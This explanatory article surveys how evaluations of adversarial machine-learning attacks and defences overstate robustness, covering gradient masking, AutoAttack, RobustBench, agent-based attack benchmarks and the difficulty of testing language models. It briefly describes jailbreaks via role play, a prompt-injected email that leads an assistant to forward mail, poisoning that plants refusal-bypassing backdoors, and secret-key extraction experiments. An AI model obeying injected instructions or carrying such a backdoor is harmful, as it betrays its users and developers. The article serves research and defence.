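# How reliable are evaluations of attacks and defences in adversarial machine learning?

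## What an evaluation of attacks and defences measures

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Guessing the password to a company's server is a matter for ordinary computer security, even if the server holds a model.

Cryptographers can often prove, under stated conditions, that a scheme is secure. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, points out that nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in common use. Most defences are therefore trusted because they have survived tests, and that trust can be no more reliable than the tests.

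### Attacks on a model in use and attacks on its training

Some attackers alter a model's inputs rather than the model itself. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model get it wrong. In a well-known case, researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, and an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture a label) no longer recognised the signs.

Language models are vulnerable to two related attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets the model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, then ask that character the forbidden question. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. For example, an attacker emails a person whose assistant program reads their mail. The message contains an instruction to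 forward certain emails to an outside address, and the assistant follows the instruction. This can happen because the model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text.

Other attackers tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. Developers of large models collect text and images from across the internet, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy a domain that appears on such a list and replace its content before the developer downloads it. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model with a backdoor might refuse dangerous requests unless the prompt contains a particular word. To use a backdoor, the attacker must be able to alter some of the training data and later get the trigger into an input.

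### The threat model

An evaluation needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, argues that without a threat model, either no experiment can contradict the claim that a defence works, or a trivial experiment can.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and has no use for an error that flags a harmless program as malicious.

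An evaluation has to limit what the attacker may change, because an attacker who can alter an image without restriction can turn a cat into a dog, and then "dog" is the right label. Image researchers therefore usually allow only small changes. A common rule is that the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which leaves the picture looking the same to a person.

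Real attackers do not follow such rules. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Carlini and colleagues still defend the pixel rule. They concede that resistance to small changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Their judgement is unproven, but it explains why the field has spent so long on a threat model that resembles few real attacks.

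A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be labels alone or include confidence scores. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attackers can often get around their limited access by training a substitute model, finding adversarial examples for it with full access, and trying them on the real target, because many of these examples fool the target too.

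Security practice assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle named after the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set it out in 1883. Designs leak, and a defence that depends on a secret design then fails everywhere at once. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and the attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. For example, a system may draw fresh randomness for each prediction, but it may not rely on adding one fixed random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtraction.

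A proper test of a defence uses adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or tunes against that defence. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box attackers under the same limits, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

The threat model also limits which attacks can refute a defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes does not refute that claim, though it may show that the claim is of little practical use.

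### Robust accuracy, and why tests overstate it

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the worst attack the threat model allows. Take $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and write $A(x_i)$ for the set of all versions of $x_i$ that the attacker may submit, the unaltered one included. Then

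$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$ is 1 if the model $f$ labels the version $x'$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, the score for an input is 0 if the model mislabels even one version in $A(x_i)$. The sum then averages these worst-case scores over the inputs.

For a realistic model, nobody can compute the minimum by trying every version of an input in $A(x_i)$. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, and if the attacker may move each of them by up to 8 steps in either direction, the set has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 members. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches a tiny part of the set and returns the most damaging version it finds. Because that version belongs to $A(x_i)$, the model's score on it cannot be lower than the minimum over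 the whole set. The same holds for every input and therefore for the average, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly before any attack. For 40 of them, the researchers' attack finds an allowed change to the image that makes the model mislabel it. A perfect attack would succeed on 70. The researchers therefore report a robust accuracy of 60%, when the true figure is 30%.

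Repeating the test on 10,000 images of the same kind would shrink the random error, but the result would still come out near 60%. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the quantity of interest. Loss under one particular attack is a biased estimate, and the bias always makes the model look more robust than it is. The paper calls the gap between the estimate and the true value the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This gap can be much larger than the 30 points in the example. When Uesato and colleagues re-tested one denoising defence for photographs, its accuracy fell from 75% under the original style of evaluation to 0% under a stronger attack.

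Only a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated bound can change a prediction, limits robust accuracy from below.

Attacks can miss errors partly because of what they maximise. The error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. Attacks on classifiers therefore usually maximise the loss, a smoother substitute that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains why this must sometimes fail. The loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so an attack can increase the loss without increasing the error.

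An attack that searches for the altered image with the highest loss can miss an error. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. With logarithms to base 2, it is never lower than the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. But a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In a case with ten labels, one altered image leaves 20% of the probability on the correct label and about 9% on each of the others. The loss is 2.32, although the model's answer is still right. Another altered image leaves 45% on the correct label and puts 55% on a single wrong one, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 1.15. The search selects the first image and misses the error in the second. Searches also fail through gradient masking, where the model still makes errors but its gradients no longer help the attacker find them.

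People who study attacks tend to report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its stated goal. A measured ASR is normally a lower bound on what the best attacker could do. In the example above it is 40%, whereas a perfect attack would reach 70%. ASR and robust accuracy add up to 100% in that example only because the model classified every image correctly before the attack. If it had misclassified 10 of the 100 images before any attack, and the attack had then broken 36 of the other 90, the ASR on those 90 would still be 40%, but robust accuracy would be 54%. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example has to start from a correctly labelled input, so readers have to check which inputs an ASR was calculated on.

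### What a success proves and what a failure proves

Anyone can verify a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the model and checking the label. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model is strong or that the search was weak. Of the 100 images in the example, the 40 that the attack broke are certainly vulnerable. A perfect attack would also break 30 of the 60 that survived, so only half of the surviving images are safe.

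Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, the chance of seeing a failure in a million trials is slightly less than 0.1%. But an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately may find the failure right away. Vassilev and colleagues similarly warn that tests of language models may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find.

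A failed attack is evidence for a defence only to the extent that the attack would have found adversarial examples if the model had any, a question that Uesato and colleagues put at the centre of their method. Testers can gather evidence on this by running the attack on a model they know to be weak. If it fails there too, its failure on the defended model is no evidence for the defence. They can also remove the limit on the size of the changes, in which case any working attack on an image classifier should succeed every time. If an attack passes such checks and still fails against a defence, that is decent evidence for the defence, though someone may later find a better attack.

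The people who test a defence are often the ones who built it, which tempts them to stop at the first failed attack. Outsiders do not often check the results. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues put the ratio at one paper that re-tests earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones.

The same asymmetry applies to poisoning. If an experimenter plants one kind of poison in the training data and sees no effect compared with a model trained on clean data, the result applies only to that kind of poison, and another kind might still work.

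### Where an evaluation can go wrong

The upper-bound argument holds only if every success that the testers count is real and stays within the threat model. Otherwise, the evaluation can understate robustness. Errors in both directions can enter through the threat model, the search, the judging, the averaging and the comparison with other results.

A defence can look strong because the threat model gives the attacker too little knowledge, or weak because the threat model sets no limit on what counts as an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who doubt in *Position* whether research on attacks against language models is making progress, give an example of the second problem. A prompt that contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it will produce harmful output, but it reveals no meaningful new weakness. Image researchers could limit attacks to small pixel changes. Rando and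 colleagues see no equally natural limit for jailbreaks, since the developer wants the model never to produce the harmful text, whatever the prompt.

When the search for a successful attack errs, it almost always makes the defence look stronger than it is. Existing attacks have settings that their inventors tuned on older defences, so they may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

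Judging is simple for image classifiers, where a program compares two labels. A language model produces free text, and researchers mostly rely on a judge, often a second language model, to decide whether that text is harmful. Rando and colleagues report that many judges count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless, which inflates the ASR. The opposite error occurs when a defence uses an output filter that resembles the judge. The filter blocks whatever the judge would have flagged, so the defence gets a nearly perfect score even if harmful text that both overlook gets through.

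When testers use more than one attack, how they average the results matters. Suppose the first attack breaks 40 of the 100 images and a second breaks 35, including 20 that the first also broke. Robust accuracy is 60% against the first attack and 65% against the second. Against both it is 45%, not the lower of the two figures, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, and together they break 55. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each input before averaging. They add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure, so the correction is not always this large.

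Errors in measuring individual attacks and defences carry over into comparisons between them. Vassilev and colleagues describe results in the field as routinely incomparable, because papers start from different assumptions and use different methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, likewise argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that measure different things or measure them badly. Even two careful tests under the same threat model may not settle which defence is stronger. Suppose one defence has a measured robustness of 60% but a true robustness of 30%, while a second measures 50% and has a true value of 45%, because its testers searched harder for successful attacks. The published figures would then rank the weaker defence first.

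## How weak attacks made image classifiers look robust

In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 published defences, all but one for image classifiers. They found 30 to be weaker than the original tests had suggested, and most of the 30 added little or no robustness. The defences had looked strong because the attacks in the original tests failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

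### Projected gradient descent

Many of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Others used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are much easier to classify. On CIFAR-10, testers usually let an attack change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write this limit as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

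The standard way to search within this limit is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the loss, which shows for each colour value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Despite the word "descent", the attack climbs towards a higher loss. Each step follows the formula

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

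Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $B$ the set of images within ε of the original. The attack usually starts at a random image in $B$. The sign function reduces the gradient to a direction for each colour value, up or down, and the attack moves the value by $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection, Proj, then moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. Testers repeat this for ten to several thousand steps and check whether the model mislabels the result.

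Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original picture, so the attacker may move it between 112 and 128. The random start puts it at 124, and the step size is 3. If the gradient is positive, the value rises to 127. If the gradient is positive again, the value rises to 130, and the projection cuts it back to 128. The other values have changed too, so the gradient for this one may turn negative, and the next step would then lower it to 125.

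An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step. It takes little computation, but Carlini and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that its inventors never intended it as a strong test of robustness.

### When the gradient is useless

PGD needs a gradient that points towards errors, so gradient masking defeats it.

Take a model with a single input value $x$ and two possible labels, A and B. It answers A if $x$ is below 0.55 and B if $x$ is above. The original input is 0.50, the correct label is A, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to 0.1. An error is therefore within reach, for example at 0.56. Suppose the model computes a score of $s(0.55 - x)$ for label A and 0 for label B, where $s$ is a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way. The slope of the loss is then

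$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{s}{1 + e^{\,s(0.55 - x)}}.$$

With $s = 10$, the slope at 0.50 is about 3.8. The attack increases $x$ in steps of 0.02 and after three steps reaches 0.56, where the model answers B. With $s = 10{,}000$, the slope at 0.50 is about $7 \times 10^{-214}$, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. The attack therefore stays at 0.50 and finds no error. The error at 0.56 is still there, because $s$ does not affect which label the model chooses.

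A random start would often make the attack succeed in this example, since a quarter of the permitted range lies above 0.55. But in a picture with 3,072 values, the errors can take up so little of the permitted set that random starts miss them.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed the same effect on a real CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's scores were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was computed as zero, so PGD rarely fooled it. Dividing all the scores by a constant cannot change any of the classifier's answers, but it let PGD fool the classifier on many more images.

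In that case, scale caused the masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence's design can mask gradients, with a countermeasure for each.

Shattered gradients occur when part of the defence has no usable derivative. For example, thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the string unchanged, which makes the derivative zero. Testers can get around this by running the defence as it is but replacing the encoding with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

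Randomised defences produce stochastic gradients. One such defence resizes each image by a random amount and adds random padding before the model classifies it. A gradient the attacker computes for one draw may be useless for the next, so testers average the gradient over many draws.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that chain many computations together. PixelDefend, for example, uses a second model to clean up the image before classification. The gradient is the product of the slopes of all the steps, so it can shrink almost to zero or grow too large to use. Athalye and colleagues suggest rewriting the problem so that the attack no longer has to compute gradients through the chain, though a smooth approximation was enough against PixelDefend.

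### What the re-evaluations found

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, which try to recognise and reject adversarial examples, and evaded all of them. Five detectors did not increase robustness, three increased it slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One detector added an extra label, "adversarial", to an MNIST classifier and trained it to put altered images there. The detector caught 98.5% of altered images when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and its extra label together, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than those needed for the undefended model. The result depended on what the attack maximised. With the most obvious choice of loss, many of the detectors would have looked much stronger than they were.

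*Adversarial Example Defenses*, another paper from 2017, reports that combining weak defences, including detectors, gave little more protection than using them individually.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model each defence's inventors had chosen. Accuracy fell from over 60% to 0% for one defence that transforms photographs before classification, and from 32.8% to 0% for the random resizing defence.

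The two defences that survived both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. The better-known one, by Aleksander Madry and others, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit on how much an attack may change an image. The other had a reported accuracy of only 16%, at half that limit.

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a new defence tested it against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the defences had also improved. They chose thirteen from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The table lists CIFAR-10 results from the 2018 and 2020 studies for changes of up to about 8/255.

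| Defence | How it works | Re-tested by | Accuracy in original test | Accuracy in re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns colour values into strings of ones and zeros | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans up the image with a second model | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
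| Error-correcting codes | Combines classifiers that each split the ten labels into two groups | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with random others and averages the results | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each label | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

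Adversarial training alone often accounted for the remaining accuracy. The model used with mixup inference, for example, had 42.5% accuracy without the defence, so the defence added little more than one percentage point. Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net made adversarial training less effective. Developers had trained these models against attacks that the defence had weakened, so the training did not make them robust to strong ones.

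Some of the original tests had stopped too early. The original test of a defence called ensemble diversity used 10 steps of PGD and gave an accuracy of 48%, at a smaller perturbation limit than in the table. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they also used three random starts per image. A different type of attack, repeated a few times on the images still classified correctly, reduced accuracy to 0%.

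In other cases the attack optimised the wrong objective. One version of asymmetrical adversarial training uses a classifier to pick a label, then uses that label's detector to accept or reject the image. The inventors' adaptive attack raised the score of the most confident detector among the wrong labels, even if the classifier had picked another label. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong label at a time, fooling first the classifier and then that label's detector, and cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. They had expected the defence to hold because its inventors seemed to have done everything right.

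The stronger attacks that broke these defences required no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues found that the defences' inventors had often reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without working out how to change it for the new defence. They conclude that no fixed procedure can replace adapting the attack to each defence.

The evidence that these defences failed is strong. In all but one case, the developers Tramèr and colleagues contacted accepted that the attacks worked. It is less clear how common such failures were across the field. Athalye and colleagues covered every accepted ICLR defence that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, so seven out of nine is a fair estimate for that conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas. They did not drop any after seeing the results, but the failure of all thirteen doesn't mean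 every defence of the time would have failed.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

The original papers contained signs of many of the failures. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turns these signs into checks that testers can run on their own attacks. Athalye and colleagues had already proposed several of these checks.

| What should happen | What it suggests if it does not |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps succeeds more often than one with a single step | The longer search is getting stuck |
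| Attacks that use gradients succeed more often than attacks that do not | The defence masks its gradients |
| Success rises with the size of the permitted change and finally reaches 100% | The attack misses errors that must exist |
| 10,000 random changes per image succeed less often than the gradient attack | The gradient leads away from the errors |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The search stops too early |
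| The attack succeeds once the tester fixes a random defence to a single draw | Something other than the randomness is stopping the attack |
| The attack succeeds on an undefended model with the same non-differentiable part | That part blocks the attack without making the model robust |
| The adaptive attack succeeds more often than attacks that ignore the defence | The adaptation is poor |

Thermometer encoding fails the comparison between attacks with and without gradients. In its inventors' tests, accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples taken from another model. An attacker with full access to the model could also have used those examples, so the white-box attack must have been faulty.

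The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess among the ten labels. The defence's inventors noticed that accuracy fell as the limit grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking, but it should have fallen to the level of guessing or below. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable.

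An odd result can also point to a programming error. Against another detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and 32% with another, although switching between these two usually changes the success rate by a few percentage points at most. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code's version of PGD left out the sign function, so the steps became tiny whenever the gradient was small.

Passing the checks does not prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues expect some useless defences to pass all of them, and note that some of the strongest, including Madry's adversarial training, do not meet every item. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guide sometimes got the evaluation wrong, which they attributed to the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence.

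### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss so far has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best image found.

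One of the two uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a new one, the difference of logits ratio, which removes the problem of scale. Write $z_y$ for the model's score for the correct label, $z_w$ for its highest score for any wrong label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores overall. In its basic form the loss is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

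Suppose the correct label has a score of 500 and the next two labels have 480 and 400. The loss is −(500 − 480)/(500 − 400), or −0.2. If the developer divides all the scores by 1,000, the loss is still −0.2, so the size of the scores can no longer make the gradient vanish. The loss becomes positive only if the model's answer is wrong.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where they are masked. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier attacks failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

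Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. In a separate comparison, changing the loss had more effect than changing the step size. The best ordinary version of PGD with the usual loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. Automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.0%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 48.5%.

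In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The leaderboard allows changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The maintainers run the test themselves, so a model can no longer rank higher just because its developers attacked it less thoroughly.

However, a fixed attack cannot be adapted to an unusual defence. RobustBench therefore excludes models whose gradients are zero by design, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. These resemble the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues had found to mask gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make attacks harder without adding much robustness, but they admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, which would omit even a good defence of an excluded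 kind.

For the models the leaderboard admits, AutoAttack seems to come close to the best known attacks. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, and an additional attack by the model's developers lowered this by only 0.02 percentage points. The true figure could still be much lower if both attacks miss the same errors. Developers may also design models around AutoAttack, so the leaderboard accepts results from outside adaptive attacks and marks entries where AutoAttack may be unreliable. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it only as a minimum test.

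### Bounded robustness in 2025 and 2026

The standard tools have hardly changed. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack to measure robustness.

Adversarial training is still the main defence that holds up against adaptive attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, from May 2026, it becomes hard to apply as models grow, protects poorly against kinds of change not included in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. VanillaBench finds that the newest robust models have reduced this loss of accuracy, but it remains substantial, especially on datasets with more labels. No current defence combines practical robustness with proofs and the ability to scale, according to *Laundering AI Authority*.

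The same evaluation error has reappeared in research on privacy. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct a model's training data, and some defences against them change the gradients that the attacks need. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers kept testing such defences with fixed attacks and settings, and that simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more private information. Several recent defences had seemed to be exceptions to a proposed trade-off between privacy and robustness to adversarial examples, but they fitted it much better under the stronger attacks.

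Comparisons between attacks also have problems, such as the unequal computing budgets that Cinà, Pintor and colleagues describe in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025).

### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

Re-testing a defence takes a lot of work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as evaluating them. Re-testing also brings little academic reward, because researchers seldom consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. Attack papers therefore tend to break several at once.

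*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could take over the work of attacking defences. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples. Scoring is simple because the testers only need to measure the model's accuracy on the resulting images.

To collect defences, the researchers searched about 612,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and had public code. After a few hours' work on each, they got only 46 to run. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. These failures aren't evidence about whether the defences work, but they make the published results hard for outsiders to check. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations. The researchers added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose authors had rewritten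 them to be short and easy to analyse.

An agent built on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Success on tidy exercises was a poor guide to success on real research code. The agents did not do significantly better when the researchers gave them a published paper that explained how to break the defence.

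Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, meaning that no single recipe works on every defence. An agent that reads a defence's paper and code could in principle work out a new attack each time, as a human tester does. Agents in early 2025 could rarely do this, but much stronger models have appeared since, so the 21% is not a good estimate of what agents can do now. A higher score would also need careful interpretation, because the benchmark includes defences that researchers had already broken in published work, and a model may have seen the solution during training. Some of the benchmark's implementations may also be weaker than the defences their inventors intended, so Carlini and colleagues warn against treating an agent's success as a definitive break.

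## Why language models are harder to test

Researchers who tested image classifiers knew the correct label of every picture and how much an attacker could change each pixel, and they could usually inspect the model. They still overstated robustness for years. Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models lacks most of these advantages. In their view, its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so another decade of work may bring little progress. An early version of their paper was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), and the version for the 2026 ICML conference is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (LLMs are large language models).

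### Harm has no formal definition

Developers want language models to be harmless, but people disagree about what that means. Suppose a user gets a model to write instructions for a bomb, but the bomb wouldn't work. A tester could count the attack as a success because the model did not refuse, or as a failure because the answer is useless. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts may not be able to tell whether such instructions would work. Researchers mostly rely on judge models, which also make errors.

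Some benchmarks also count a developer's choices as a lack of robustness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that treat copying protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's requests concern copyright. A model that grants all of these and resists every attack on the rest has an attack success rate of 20%, even though no attack had any effect on it.

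Testers also have to check that a defended model is still useful, since a model that refuses every request would resist every jailbreak. For an image classifier, they can measure accuracy on unaltered pictures, but people use language models for so many purposes that no single test can measure how much usefulness a defence removes.

### Attackers have few limits

Researchers almost never limit what a jailbreak prompt may contain. Attackers have used role play, very long inputs, multi-turn conversations and strings of apparent gibberish. A defence may stop one of these but miss another, so results from papers that used different attacks are hard to compare.

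Some attackers can change the model as well as the prompt. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. This threat model would be pointless for an image classifier, because the attacker could just train it to give wrong labels. Someone who wants dangerous information from a language model may not care if fine-tuning makes it worse at other tasks.

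Researchers have therefore tried to build models that resist fine-tuning. To test one, they have to search through possible parameters as well as prompts. Rando and colleagues estimate that the parameter space often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the input space. Testers also have to choose more settings for the attack, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong.

### Gradients are a poor guide through text

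Projected gradient descent works on images because a slight change to a colour value changes the loss slightly. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens, and the loss after replacing one may be quite different from what the gradient suggested. Trying every possible prompt is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens.

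Attackers also lack a formula for harm to maximise. Many automated attacks instead search for inputs that make the model more likely to start its answer with an agreeable phrase. But a model can start agreeably and then write nothing useful, or give a harmful answer without the phrase. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

Research from 2024 found that people were still better than automated methods at jailbreaking models. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks typically succeeded well under 100% of the time, even against undefended models. Researchers who combined hand-written prompts with automated search came close to 100%, so the lower success rates had overstated the models' robustness. These comparisons used older models and attacks, and automated methods may have caught up since.

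The weakness of automated attacks also removes a useful check. If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, the tester knows that the attack is faulty. Attacks on language models already have no such limit, but they may still fail without a lot of human work, so the tester can't tell from a failure whether the model is strong or the attack is weak.

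Certificates, or provable guarantees, could reduce uncertainty about a model's robustness, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most defences still lack them and that researchers have yet to find a complete formal definition of robustness for text. The main verification tools work only on small networks, although the paper predicts that they will eventually be able to verify some individual properties of much larger models.

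The lack of strong automated attacks also makes it harder to develop defences, because adversarial training depends on such attacks. For language models, developers mostly train against jailbreaks they already know, or add filters. Schwinn and colleagues doubted in early 2025 that outsiders would re-test many of these defences, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Outsiders have since run adaptive tests on 12 language-model defences.

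### Closed models that change

Many leading models are available only through a company's online service. The company can change the model or add a filter without telling anyone, so researchers may not know what they are testing. In 2023, researchers developed attacks on open models that also worked on the largest commercial ones. Some companies soon updated their models to resist these attacks. Schwinn and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell whether the updates made the models more robust in general or only against this kind of attack.

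In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attack's success can depend on the model's version. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and another in 16.11%, so a paper that gave only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure.

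Open models have a similar problem, because people often run compressed copies that store each parameter with fewer bits. Evertz and colleagues tested two distributors' 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B, a model for writing code, and the attack success rate was 15.49% for one and 58.16% for the other. Heavy compression often made models more vulnerable, but there were exceptions. In one set of Llama 2 7B copies, the 2-bit copy was the hardest to attack, with a success rate of 1.61%, compared with 6.14% for the uncompressed model.

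The same researchers looked for nine common pitfalls in all 72 relevant papers from eight leading conferences on security and software engineering in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers examined each paper separately, then discussed their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall, fully or partly. The table lists the most common pitfalls, including cases the reviewers considered likely or partial.

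| Pitfall | What it means | Papers affected, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the exact model version | 62 |
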